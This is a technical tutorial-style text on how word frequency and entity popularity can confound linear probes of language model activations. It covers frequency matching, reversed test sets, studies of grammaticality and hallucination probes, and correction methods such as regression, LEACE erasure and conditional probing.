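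The best probe's 17-point lead shows that the activations contain information beyond what this classifier extracts from the metadata. But the probe may still rely partly on which conflict the text is about. Testing it within one conflict at a time would rule that out.

### What equal and unequal scores leave open

If a direction and the counts have the same accuracy, the direction need not be a frequency direction. Suppose that a direction orders a share $a$ of word pairs correctly, that the counts order a share $b$ correctly, and that there are no ties. The share of pairs on which they give the same order then lies between

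$$|a + b - 1| \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |a - b|.$$

If a concept direction and word frequency are each right on 65% of pairs, they could agree on every pair or on as few as 30% of them. In Garí Soler and Apidianaki's question-answering test, one word2vec direction had exactly the same accuracy, precision and recall as frequency, but the two could still have given different answers to most of the questions.

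A direction that scores higher than log frequency can still depend on frequency. In the two-direction example, the pure concept direction and the difference of means both beat log frequency by four points, even though the difference of means aligns more with frequency than with the concept.

Two further measurements would tell them apart. The first is the correlation between a direction's scores and log frequency within each class. Measuring within classes matters because the classes differ in frequency, so even a pure concept direction correlates with frequency across the whole list. The second is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the score and log frequency together. The table gives both measurements for the same example, in which log frequency alone gives 65% accuracy.

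| Direction | Accuracy | Correlation with log frequency within a class | Accuracy with log frequency added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 69% | 0.00 | 73% |
| Difference of means | 69% | 0.78 | 69% |
| Discriminant | 72% | 0.46 | 73% |
| Frequency | 62% | 0.85 | 65% |

Adding log frequency improves the concept direction by four points because the two contain different information. It doesn't improve the difference of means, which already contains a lot of frequency information. Adding the frequency direction's scores to log frequency doesn't improve on log frequency alone.

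These measurements depend on accurate counts. BERT's activations may reflect how often a word occurred in BERT's own training text, and Google's web counts only estimate that. A direction that encodes only frequency could therefore predict slightly better than the counts do, and a researcher might mistake the gain for evidence of the concept. The within-class correlation can also mislead, because it can come from the concept itself if words that express the concept more strongly within a class also tend to be rarer.

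The most direct evidence comes from items that the direction and the counts rank differently. One of the Wilkinson scales ranks "huge" above "enormous", although "huge" is more common, so a frequency ranking that treats rarer words as more intense reverses the pair. If an intensity direction encoded only frequency, it would also reverse them.

The published totals for Wilkinson show that BERT's direction correctly orders most of the pairs that frequency gets wrong. Of the 61 pairs, frequency got 46 right and 15 wrong, while the BERT direction from web sentences got 56 right and 5 wrong. Even if all 5 of the direction's errors were among the 15 pairs that frequency got wrong, it ordered the other 10 correctly. The direction that Lin and colleagues took from BERT-base made two errors, so it ordered at least 13 of the 15 correctly. A pure frequency direction would have got none of them right,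 apart from any pairs whose frequency order is different in BERT's training text.

The totals for the other English datasets are less informative. On Crowd, BERT's direction must have been right on at least 44 of the roughly 130 pairs where frequency gave the wrong answer. On DeMelo, the minimum is about 39 of 233. The true numbers could be much higher, and some of the frequency errors are ties that the direction would probably get wrong too.

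For English adjectives, the BERT intensity direction captures more than word frequency. The evidence is strongest on Wilkinson, although its pairs come from only 21 scales and many share a word, so they are not independent tests. The direction may still partly reflect how rare a word is, since a mixture of intensity and frequency could also rank most of the disputed pairs correctly. Measuring this effect would require the scores of individual words, or a test set in which strong and mild adjectives are equally common.

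## Testing probes on frequency-matched and reversed examples

Frequency matching means choosing strong and mild adjectives that are equally common, so that a probe cannot use frequency to tell them apart. A researcher can also build a reversed test set, in which the strong adjectives are more common than the mild ones. A probe that has only learned to treat rare words as strong will get most of that set wrong.

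### Matching two word lists

To match examples by frequency, the researcher chooses a corpus, ideally the model's own training text, and decides what to count in it, such as tokens, whole words or mentions of a person. The researcher then pairs examples and counterexamples with similar log frequencies.

The table applies this to twelve adjectives. The counts are invented, but they are plausible for a corpus of a billion words.

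| Mild word | Count | Log count | Strong word | Count | Log count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 100,000 | 5.00 | huge | 90,000 | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| funny | 40,000 | 4.60 | terrible | 33,000 | 4.52 | 0.08 |
| damp | 5,000 | 3.70 | freezing | 6,000 | 3.78 | −0.08 |
| palatable | 1,000 | 3.00 | scorching | 1,200 | 3.08 | −0.08 |
| good | 500,000 | 5.70 | delicious | 12,000 | 4.08 | no match |
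| tired | 25,000 | 4.40 | gargantuan | 500 | 2.70 | no match |

Across all twelve words, the strong words are about 3.5 times rarer than the mild ones, a gap of 0.55 in mean log frequency. With a tolerance of 0.1, a strong word and a mild word can form a pair if neither is more than 1.26 times as common as the other. Four pairs qualify, and the gap in mean log frequency between their strong and mild words is less than 0.01. The words in a pair don't have to describe the same quality, because the aim is only to balance frequency between the two lists.

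With longer lists, it is easier to sort the words into bins by log frequency and draw equal numbers of strong and mild words from each bin. Narrow bins balance the whole distribution, which is safer than balancing only the mean. Suppose half of the strong words have a log frequency of 2 and half have 6, while every mild word has 4. The means are equal, but a probe could still separate the lists if some part of the activation is large for both very rare and very common words. Schnabel and colleagues found that the frequency direction in static embeddings changes across the frequency range, so such a curved encoding is possible. Plotting both frequency distributions would show the mismatch.

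Bins can also be used to build a control task that depends on frequency, unlike Hewitt and Liang's random labels. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes Pythia-160M at 32 points in training for word categories from WordNet, a dictionary database. One control replaces the tokens in each category with random tokens from the same bins of frequency, length and several other properties. Another shuffles the labels within the bins. The random labels then correlate with frequency about as closely as the real ones do, so a probe can do better on the real labels only by using something other than frequency. The match is approximate because the method relaxes it when a bin is empty and counts tokens in held-out text instead of the training corpus.

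Testing the original probe on frequency-matched words shows whether it relied on frequency. We can also train a new probe on these words to see whether the concept is still readable when frequency doesn't predict the label.

### Reversing the link between label and frequency

A reversed test set for adjective strength could contrast common strong words, such as "delicious" (12,000 occurrences) and "hilarious" (9,000), with rare mild ones, such as "peckish" (300) and "drizzly" (200). These counts are invented for illustration.

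Reversing the frequency gap is a more sensitive test than equalizing frequencies. In the earlier two-direction example, the difference of means classified 69% of words correctly on lists with the original imbalance and 58% on lists with equal frequencies. On lists where the gap is the same size but reversed, the difference of means classifies only 46% correctly, worse than chance. From the original lists to the reversed ones, the discriminant's accuracy falls from 72% to 60% and the pure frequency direction's from 62% to 38%, while the pure concept direction's stays at 69%.

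A reversed test is also useful after training on matched words, because the learned direction can still respond to frequency if the concept and frequency directions overlap. With the cosine of 0.5 used earlier, the difference of means would classify 73% of words correctly when a frequency gap of 0.6 favours the right answer and 56% when the same gap opposes it. An equal-frequency test would not reveal this difference.

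A drop in accuracy on a reversed set is easiest to interpret if only the words' frequency changes. But rare mild adjectives may also be informal or old-fashioned, and a model may know less about them. Testing the probe on both strong and mild rare words helps to separate these effects from reliance on frequency. If the probe does badly there too, the model may represent strength less clearly in rare words. If it does well there but fails on the reversed set, it is more likely to be relying on frequency.

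### What matching costs

Matching discards words that have no counterpart of similar frequency in the other class. If log frequencies in two equally long lists are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the means differ by 0.6, at most about 71% of the words can be matched. If the means differ by 1.6, this falls to 32%. Matching on more variables discards more data. *Fresh in memory* (2025), which tests whether activations reveal how recently a model trained on something, balances six activation statistics jointly. With only five bins per statistic, there would be 15,625 combinations, and only those that contain examples from both classes are usable.

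The words left after frequency matching may also be atypical. In English, matching mostly keeps common strong adjectives and rare mild ones, so a result for them may not hold for a common mild word like "good" or a rare strong word like "gargantuan". Common strong words may also have lost some of their force, since people often call a minor inconvenience "terrible".

Errors in the counts leave part of the imbalance in place. Suppose that public counts typically differ from the model's training counts by a factor of two, or 0.3 in log frequency, and that the true log frequencies in each list have a standard deviation of 0.8. A strong word with an unusually high public count is then probably rarer in the training text than the count suggests, and the opposite holds for a mild word with an unusually low one. The share of the original gap that remains after perfect matching on the public counts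 is

$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.8^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.12.$$

A gap of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.07. But if the public counts were off by a factor of ten, about 60% of the gap would remain.

Matching can also introduce new imbalances. In the table, two of the six strong words end in "-ing" before matching and two of the four do after, while none of the mild words do. A probe could use this difference in word form instead of strength. Researchers therefore need to compare length, part of speech and the number of tokens per word again after matching.

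### Probability and grammaticality

Many studies test a model's grammar by checking whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. But probability also depends on how common the words are and how plausible the sentence is, so Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for grammaticality in activations instead. They used differences of means at the last layer of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 models. Their data include BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

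Their main probes read the activation at the final punctuation mark. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also probes the last token, usually a punctuation mark, but uses logistic regression. The current token's frequency can hardly help either probe, as in the earlier full-stop example, but the activation can still carry information about how rare the earlier words are or how probable the whole sentence is.

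Li and Kim tested the second possibility by changing the sentences from which they built the direction. In one condition, the grammatical sentences came from the least probable 20% and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. In another, the grammatical sentences were the more probable ones. A third placed no restriction on probability. None of the training sentences came from the test dataset. In the first condition, a probe that tracked only probability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, so its accuracy should fall to chance or below.

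Accuracy barely changed. When probability opposed the label, the largest drop for any model was 3.19 percentage points, and one model gained 6.12 points. When probability favoured the label, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.61 points to a gain of 1.53. Except in the smallest models, almost every probe that had worked without the restriction still worked when probability opposed the label. These results are strong evidence that the direction represents more than probability.

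However, successful probes in the five strongest models averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English, about 17 points above chance. Losing three points would remove almost a fifth of that margin, so probability may contribute a little in some models.

This experiment reversed only the training data, and it controlled string probability rather than token frequency. A sentence can be improbable because it contains rare words, is long, or describes something strange. The improbable grammatical sentences probably contained rarer words on average, so the result is indirect evidence against a frequency confound. Li and Kim don't report word frequencies for the two groups, so the size of that difference is unknown.

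Another of Li and Kim's tests bears more directly on frequency. For 40 BLiMP datasets, they trained probes just before one sentence in each pair becomes ungrammatical, at that point, and at the end of the sentence. If the earlier words in the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differed in frequency, a probe could use that difference before the error appears. The probes found no signal before the error in any of the 25 models, but they found one at the later positions in all of them. The word that causes the error could still differ in frequency from its grammatical counterpart. To keep the probes from relying on the identity of the current token, Li and Kim subtracted an average activation for each token before training them.

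They also tested probes on implausible sentences, in which the nouns do not fit the verbs. Accuracy was on average only 1.06 points lower than on plausible sentences, and the largest drop for any model was 4.34 points. The grammaticality direction still works when two properties that correlate with frequency change, but nobody appears to have tested it with token frequency itself reversed.

### The same grammar with rarer words

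*FreqBLiMP* provides sentences for such a test. It regenerates BLiMP's sentence pairs with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three separate ranges on the Zipf scale: 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2 and 1.2 to 2.2. Function words and names stay the same. The median content word in the rarest set is about 160 times rarer than the median content word in the most common set.

BLiMP's vocabulary was too small for this, so the researchers added words from WordNet and other databases. Each new word had to fit the template's grammar. A verb in a passive sentence, for example, had to take an object. One of the pairs with the rarest words contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence using "lolled" instead of "lugged".

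A few grammatical contrasts work with only a small number of words. When fewer than ten candidates fell within the intended frequency range, the generator added the words closest to that range, so the two sentences in a pair can differ in word frequency. In one contrast at the middle frequency level, the key word was within the range in all the acceptable sentences but in only 10.7% of the unacceptable ones. A grammaticality probe trained on those pairs could use frequency to tell the sentences apart.

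The study measures the models' preferences and does not test probes. As the words became rarer, all seven base models (those without instruction tuning) gave the grammatical sentences steadily lower probabilities. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. But the models' accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Rare words lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair but usually did not change which was higher.

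The contrasts differ widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. The researchers also asked six of the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. For one type of passive, accuracy fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.3% with the rarest. To reject "lolled" in a passive, a model must have learned that "loll" takes no object. For one type of subject–verb agreement, accuracy instead rose from 82.3% with common words to 87.3% with the rarest. Common words are more likely than rare ones to form misleading combinations, as in "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", where "sergeants have" sounds natural.

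Three native speakers who judged 720 pairs also had trouble with the rare words. In the contrasts where models did worse on rare words, the speakers could not decide in 15.6% of judgments with common words and 32.5% with the rarest. When they did decide, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. Keeping only pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence reduced the models' drop on rare words from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Some of the apparent effect of frequency therefore comes from sentences that people also find hard to judge.

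Rare words also split into more tokens. Sentences in the rarest set average 14.0 tokens, compared with 9.7 in the most common set, although both have about eight words. Approximate matching on token count kept 33.6% of the pairs, and exact matching kept 20.7%. The average drop in accuracy was 1.5 points before matching, 2.4 points after approximate matching and 2.7 points after exact matching. Token count therefore doesn't explain the drop, but the matched pairs are a small and possibly unusual sample.

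The two sentences in a pair normally use equally rare words, so comparing the three sets shows whether a model handles grammar less well with rare words, but not whether a probe is detecting rare words instead of ungrammaticality. To test this, a researcher could combine the sets to train a probe on acceptable sentences with common words and unacceptable sentences with rare words, then test it on the opposite combination. *FreqBLiMP* leaves tests on activations to future work.

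### If a truth probe detected famous names

Researchers also train probes to detect hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. Models answer questions about famous people more accurately than questions about obscure ones, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the model recognises the name in the question. The confound here is entity popularity rather than token frequency.

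Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They divided the wrong answers into two groups by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the answer an associated hallucination, meaning that it depended on what the model had learned about that person. They called the other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations. To take an invented example, the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that texts often mention with him, would be an associated hallucination.

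Cheang and colleagues then grouped the people by monthly Wikipedia page views. Of Llama's answers about the least popular people, 5% were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most popular people, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

Suppose a probe meant to detect truth labeled every answer about the most popular group of people true and every answer about the least popular group false, regardless of whether the answer was correct. With equal numbers of answers from each group, it would be right 73.5% of the time. Its accuracy would fall to chance on a test set where the true and false answers were about equally popular people, and below chance on a reversed set.

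The real probes did much better on one kind of hallucination than on the other. The table shows their AUROC on Llama. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each column.

| Predictor | Correct vs unassociated | Correct vs associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
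| Activation at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views alone | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe, so popularity could explain most of that probe's success. The grouping itself may also make these answers easier to separate, because it depends on how strongly the model uses the person's name, which the activations probably reflect.

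The second column is approximately a popularity-matched test, because page views can't separate correct answers from associated hallucinations there. The best probe reaches 0.69, so the activations contain some information about correctness beyond popularity, although too little for a reliable detector. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. This explanation fits the results better than popularity alone, since recall and popularity usually go together but are distinct.

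The popularity of the answer can matter too. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), the wrong answer named a more popular entity than the correct one in about 40% to 70% of errors. This is weak evidence that models favour popular answers, because roughly half would be expected if popularity made no difference. But it means a probe that responds to familiar answers would classify many false ones as true.

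*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that models that had to choose between two scientists hallucinated less often when the wrong one was more famous. A simple preference for fame cannot explain this. The results cover only the models' answers, so they do not show what a probe would detect.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Two studies from July 2026 measured familiarity directly. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish Bielik models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the question, before the model answered, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model.

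The models were much less accurate about the famous names than this suggests. Of the 42 famous athletes, the smallest model described none correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described 19. The strict grading counted some answers as wrong because a length limit had cut them off. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6 and 33. Probes could thus easily detect familiarity even in a model that got most of the facts wrong. Within the famous athletes, probes were far less consistent at telling correct answers from hallucinations. The best reached 0.93, but another scored below what random labels could produce.

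Brzezinka extended this work in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), using the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places from ten levels of page views. The study also used 240 invented names with about as many tokens as the real ones. In the largest model of each of four families, a probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so some of the probe's success may come from slightly unusual spellings in the invented names.

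This probe was trained only to recognise real names, without labels for whether answers were correct. Yet in the largest Bielik model, its scores predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 which real people and places the model would get wrong. A researcher who saw only that result could easily mistake the familiarity probe for a truth probe.

In the largest Bielik and Qwen3 models, the scores still helped predict errors after controlling for page views and entity type. The additional information in the scores might be knowledge of particular facts or familiarity that page views don't measure.

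Page views on Polish Wikipedia were a poor measure of familiarity for some models. Among real names, a probe's scores correlated with log page views at 0.28 to 0.57 on average in models trained on or adapted for Polish, but at most 0.11 in the Gemma and Qwen3 models. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1. Matching entities on these page views would therefore control for familiarity better in a Polish model than in one trained mostly on other languages.

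These studies show that familiarity can account for much of a hallucination probe's accuracy when correct answers are mostly about well-known subjects. They do not show that every truth direction is a familiarity direction. Marks and Tegmark, for example, probed true and false statements they had written, while Cheang and colleagues probed the models' own answers.

A reversed test, with true statements about obscure people and false ones about famous people, would help settle the question for a particular truth probe. The test should preferably use facts the model has already recalled correctly. The materials in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) could provide another check. The paper compares statements from well-known fiction with statements about invented entities, and treats neither kind as true or false of the real world. A probe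 that consistently gave the familiar fiction higher truth scores would be responding at least partly to familiarity.

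## Removing frequency by regression, erasure or conditional tests

Frequency matching discards words, and for some concepts too few are left. Statistical adjustment keeps all the words and corrects for frequency afterwards. The methods serve different purposes. Regression and projection estimate a concept direction with its frequency component removed. Erasure edits the activations so that linear classifiers cannot predict frequency from them, which shows what else depends on frequency. Conditional probing tests whether activations help to predict the concept when the probe is also given the word counts. An encoding probe measures how much of the variation in the activations is explained by frequency.

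### Regressing activations on log frequency

Residualization predicts each word's activation from its log frequency and keeps the part that the prediction misses:

$$r_i = h_i - \hat a - \hat\beta f_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation for word $i$, $f_i$ is its log frequency, and $\hat a$ and $\hat\beta$ are vectors with one intercept and one slope for each coordinate. The procedure has four steps:

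1. Split the words into training words and test words.
2. On the training words, fit a linear regression for each coordinate, with log frequency as the only input.
3. Subtract the predicted activation from every word's activation, using the same $\hat a$ and $\hat\beta$ for the test words.
4. Learn the concept direction from the training residuals and test it on the test residuals.

The brain-imaging study *Family lexicon* used this kind of regression to remove the effect of name length from recordings of people's responses to names. It fitted the regression on only the training items in each data split.

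Fitting the frequency regression on all the items leaks information from the test words into training, and can push accuracy below chance. In an extreme case, every strong adjective has one frequency and every mild adjective has another. Regressing out frequency on the whole dataset then makes the average activations of the two classes identical. If 80% of the words are used for training, and some coordinate happens to average 0.1 higher for the strong words in that set, it must average 0.4 lower for the strong words in the test set to keep the overall averages equal. A probe that learns from the training gap will tend to get the test words wrong. If the regression is fitted only on the training words, the training gap is zero and the probe has nothing to learn. The bias is smaller when frequency predicts the label less well.

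In the two-direction example, the classes differ by 1 along the concept direction $u$. They also differ by 0.6 in mean log frequency, which separates them by 1.2 along the frequency direction $v$. Regression on exact log frequencies gives the correct slope of 2 along $v$ and removes the whole 1.2 gap.

The regression also finds a slope along $u$, even though frequency has no effect there. Words with the concept are more common in this example, so the regression attributes part of the concept to frequency. The covariance between concept and log frequency is 0.15 and the variance of log frequency is 0.73, so the slope is 0.21. The regression therefore removes $0.21 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ of the concept gap and leaves 0.88.

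The correction also creates a new dependence on frequency within each class. All words in a class have the same true concept score, but a word ten times as common as another now scores 0.21 lower along $u$.

Adding the class label to the regression as a second input avoids both problems in this example. The slopes then come from comparisons within classes, so they are 0 along $u$ and 2 along $v$. The test words don't need labels, because the researcher subtracts only the frequency term. But if stronger words are also rarer within a class, this regression still removes some of the concept. If the concept is familiarity, any version of the regression removes part of it.

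A direction learned from residuals can still respond to frequency in the original activations. For example, with balanced lists and a cosine of 0.5 between the concept direction $u$ and the frequency direction $v$, the difference of means is $u$ both before and after the regression. To avoid this, the researcher can correct the test activations too, or make the direction perpendicular to $v$. The perpendicular direction $u - 0.5v$ does not respond to frequency and has a cosine of 0.87 with $u$.

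### When the counts are noisy

The correction is only as good as the counts. Suppose that the available log frequencies have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, so counts are typically off by a factor of 2.5. Their variance rises from 0.73 to 0.89, and the slope along $v$ falls from 2 to

$$2 \times \frac{0.73}{0.89} = 1.64.$$

The regression then subtracts only 0.98 from the frequency gap of 1.2, leaving 0.22. A larger word list does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same reduced slope.

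The ratio 0.73/0.89, or 0.82, is the reliability of the counts, the share of their variance that reflects true frequency. Dividing the slopes by a known reliability restores the full correction. Researchers can estimate the reliability by correlating two independent sets of counts, since the correlation equals the reliability when both sets have random errors of the same size. But two web corpora may share errors, which would make the counts look more reliable than they are.

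Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, analysed how measurement error affects claims that one measure predicts an outcome over and above another. False positives were most common with large samples and moderate reliability, and in some cases their rate approached 100%. They recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error.

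The two-direction example shows why a larger sample makes false positives more likely. Suppose a researcher tests whether scores on the pure frequency direction $v$ predict the class after controlling for the noisy counts. The scores contain nothing about the concept, but they contain frequency information that the counts miss. In a linear regression with a 5% significance threshold, the scores would be significant about a quarter of the time with 200 words and almost every time with 2,000. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the direction represents more than frequency.

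### Projecting out a direction

Projection removes everything that activations have along a chosen direction. If $k$ is a vector of length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (k^\top h)\,k.$$

Unlike residualization, this does not require counts for the test words. But the researcher has to choose $k$ well, and the weights of a frequency probe are generally not the right choice. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear edit removes all covariance between activations and a property only if it maps the covariance vector to zero. Here, that vector contains each coordinate's covariance with log frequency. It points in the direction activations move, on average, as frequency rises. A probe's weights can point in a different direction, as the discriminant's do.

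Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, shows the problem. It trains a classifier, projects out the classifier's weights, and repeats. *LEACE* tested it by removing part-of-speech labels from BERT. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label. The paper's own method removed 17 dimensions.

Another option is to project out the top principal components, in the hope that they contain frequency. Double-Hard Debias, for example, removes one component from word embeddings. This requires no token counts, but the components may not match frequency. In the two-direction example, the first component has a cosine of 0.99 with $v$. If $b$ were 0.1 instead of 2, frequency would add little variance and the first component would point almost exactly along $u$. Removing it would delete nearly the whole concept and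 leave the frequency effect intact. A researcher should at least check that a component's scores correlate with log frequency before removing it.

### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the smallest edit that removes the covariance, as measured by the mean squared change in the activations. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out the covariance vector, and finally undoes the rescaling. The formula is

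$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $W$ does the rescaling, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ projects onto the rescaled covariance vector.

With log frequency as the only target, the formula reduces to something simpler. Let $\hat f$ be the log frequency that a linear regression predicts from the activation, and $\bar f$ its average. Then

$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}\,(\hat f - \bar f).$$

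LEACE residualizes on predicted rather than counted frequency, so it requires token counts to fit the edit but not to apply it.

LEACE also tolerates random errors in the counts better than residualization does. It uses only the direction of the covariance between the counts and the activations. Errors unrelated to the activations add variance to the counts but do not change this covariance, so with enough words, noisy counts give the same edit as exact ones. Systematic errors can change the edit. If a corpus undercounts technical words, for example, the covariance vector tilts towards technical vocabulary, and LEACE will remove some of that too.

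The table compares the methods in the two-direction example.

| Correction | Concept gap | Frequency gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Regression, exact counts | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Regression, noisy counts | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Regression with class label, exact counts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Regression with class label, noisy counts | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| First principal component removed | 0.86 | −0.10 |
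| LEACE, exact or noisy counts | 0.87 | −0.07 |

LEACE leaves almost no frequency gap, but like regression without the label, it removes part of the concept.

### What erasure leaves behind

LEACE erases a categorical concept, such as grammatical gender or part of speech, by giving every category the same average activation. No linear predictor can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations, for any convex loss function. For a continuous quantity such as log frequency, *LEACE* gives this guarantee only for squared error, the loss that ordinary regression minimises.

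Even the stronger guarantee does not cover every measure of performance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC when the group averages are equal. For instance, if three rare words score −1, −1 and 2 and three common words all score 0, both groups average 0, but a common word outscores a rare one in two thirds of the pairs.

LEACE can also miss curved effects of frequency. A coordinate that is large for both very rare and very common words may have no covariance with log frequency, so LEACE does not remove it, but a small neural network could still use it to predict frequency. Equalizing averages also does not remove differences in spread, and Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's activations vary more for common words. A partial remedy is to divide the words into frequency bins and treat the bins as categories. LEACE then gives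 all the bins the same average activation, which removes differences in the average between bins, including curved ones. With ten bins it removes up to nine directions instead of one, so it may also remove more of the concept.

One way to check any correction is to try to predict the confound from the corrected data. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies this check to brain scans, with sex and recruitment site as the confounds, and compares regression with two ways of balancing the groups. For frequency, the check is most useful with held-out words and a nonlinear predictor, because a linear regression fitted to the same training words would show no relationship by construction.

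However, frequency will remain partly predictable if the concept itself correlates with it. In the two-direction example, including the class label in the regression removes the effect of frequency on the activations and leaves a clean concept signal. A new probe could still predict log frequency from that signal with a correlation of about 0.16, because words with the concept are more common. Removing this correlation would also remove part of the concept.

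Erasure over the whole dataset can also leave differences within each class. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, after which logistic regression could identify gender only at chance. The paper also measured the difference between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their true profession. Erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised it to 0.158. The edit made the overall average activations for women and men equal, but not necessarily the averages for female and male nurses, so a new classifier could still find a difference within professions. A frequency edit could similarly equalize rare and common words overall while leaving differences among the strong adjectives.

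*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also discusses SPLINCE, a variant that erases one property while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. This may help a classifier keep its accuracy, but it also preserves the frequency component of the difference of means, because the covariance with a two-class label is that difference multiplied by a constant.

Researchers can also apply LEACE inside a running model to test whether the model uses a property. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part of speech at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. With SAL, an older method that makes larger edits, the loss rose to 3.24. Much of the apparent effect of erasing part of speech therefore depends on what else the edit damages. Frequency correlates with part of speech, so even the smaller increase may partly reflect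 lost frequency information. Likewise, if an experiment erased frequency, any increase in loss could partly reflect lost part-of-speech information.

### Conditional probing

When the aim is only to find out whether activations contain more about a concept than word counts do, there is no need to remove anything. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares two probes that both receive the control variable. With log frequency $f$ as the control, the result is

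$$\mathrm{Perf}([f;\,h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([f;\,0]),$$

where Perf is performance on the test words. One probe receives log frequency and the activation. The other receives log frequency and a vector of zeros, so that both have inputs of the same size. If performance is measured by log loss, the difference estimates how much usable information the activations add to what frequency already provides.

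A conditional test differs from comparing a probe with a frequency-only baseline, which calculates $\mathrm{Perf}(h) - \mathrm{Perf}(f)$. Suppose a concept score and log frequency each classify 65% of words correctly and are independent within each class. The baseline comparison gives a difference of zero. Together the two predictors reach about 70%, so the conditional test gives a gain of about 5 points over frequency alone.

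In the two-direction example, adding the activations to exact log frequencies raises the probe's accuracy from 65% to 73%. The joint probe's weights on the activation then point along $u$, because the activation's frequency part adds no information to exact counts. It does add information when the counts are noisy. With the earlier error of 0.4, log frequencies alone reach 63.1%, and adding scores on the frequency direction raises this to 63.7%, a small gain that comes entirely from frequency.

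A conditional probe can also overstate what the activations add beyond frequency if it models frequency poorly. A linear probe can't fit a curved relation between frequency and the label unless its inputs include frequency bins or squared log frequency. Regularisation may also shrink the weight on log frequency and make the probe rely more on the thousands of activation coordinates. Leaving the log frequency weight unpenalised would avoid this.

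### Predicting activations from features

The encoding probe of Shen and colleagues reverses the usual direction of probing. It uses regression to predict a model's activations from known features of the text, then drops a group of features, refits, and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. The measure is unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the regression misses:

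$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{\text{squared prediction error}}{\text{total variation}} = 1 - R^2.$$

The contribution of a group is the increase in unexplained variance when it is missing.

In the two-direction example, a regression on the class label and log frequency leaves 39% of the variance unexplained. Dropping log frequency raises this to 88%, while dropping only the class label raises it to 43%. Frequency therefore adds about 50 percentage points of explained variance, and the concept adds 4. Both shares would be far smaller in real activations, which vary for many other reasons. Unlike decoding accuracy, the fitted slopes also show how far activations move when frequency or the concept changes.

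Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, one of them further trained for speech recognition. Their syntactic features included part of speech, grammatical role and depth in the syntax tree. Their lexical features were 100-dimensional static embeddings from fastText.

In all three models, dropping the lexical features increased the unexplained variance more than dropping the syntactic features. Dropping the syntactic features still increased it when the regression included the word vectors, so the activations contain syntactic information that word identity, as fastText represents it, does not explain. Both increases were larger in BERT than in the speech models.

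These results do not measure the contribution of frequency, because the lexical features are word vectors rather than counts. The vectors probably carry frequency information, since Valentini and colleagues found strong frequency effects in FastText, but they also carry meaning and grammar. Alone, they predicted a word's part of speech with 63% accuracy. To isolate frequency, a researcher would have to add log frequency as a separate feature and then remove only that feature.

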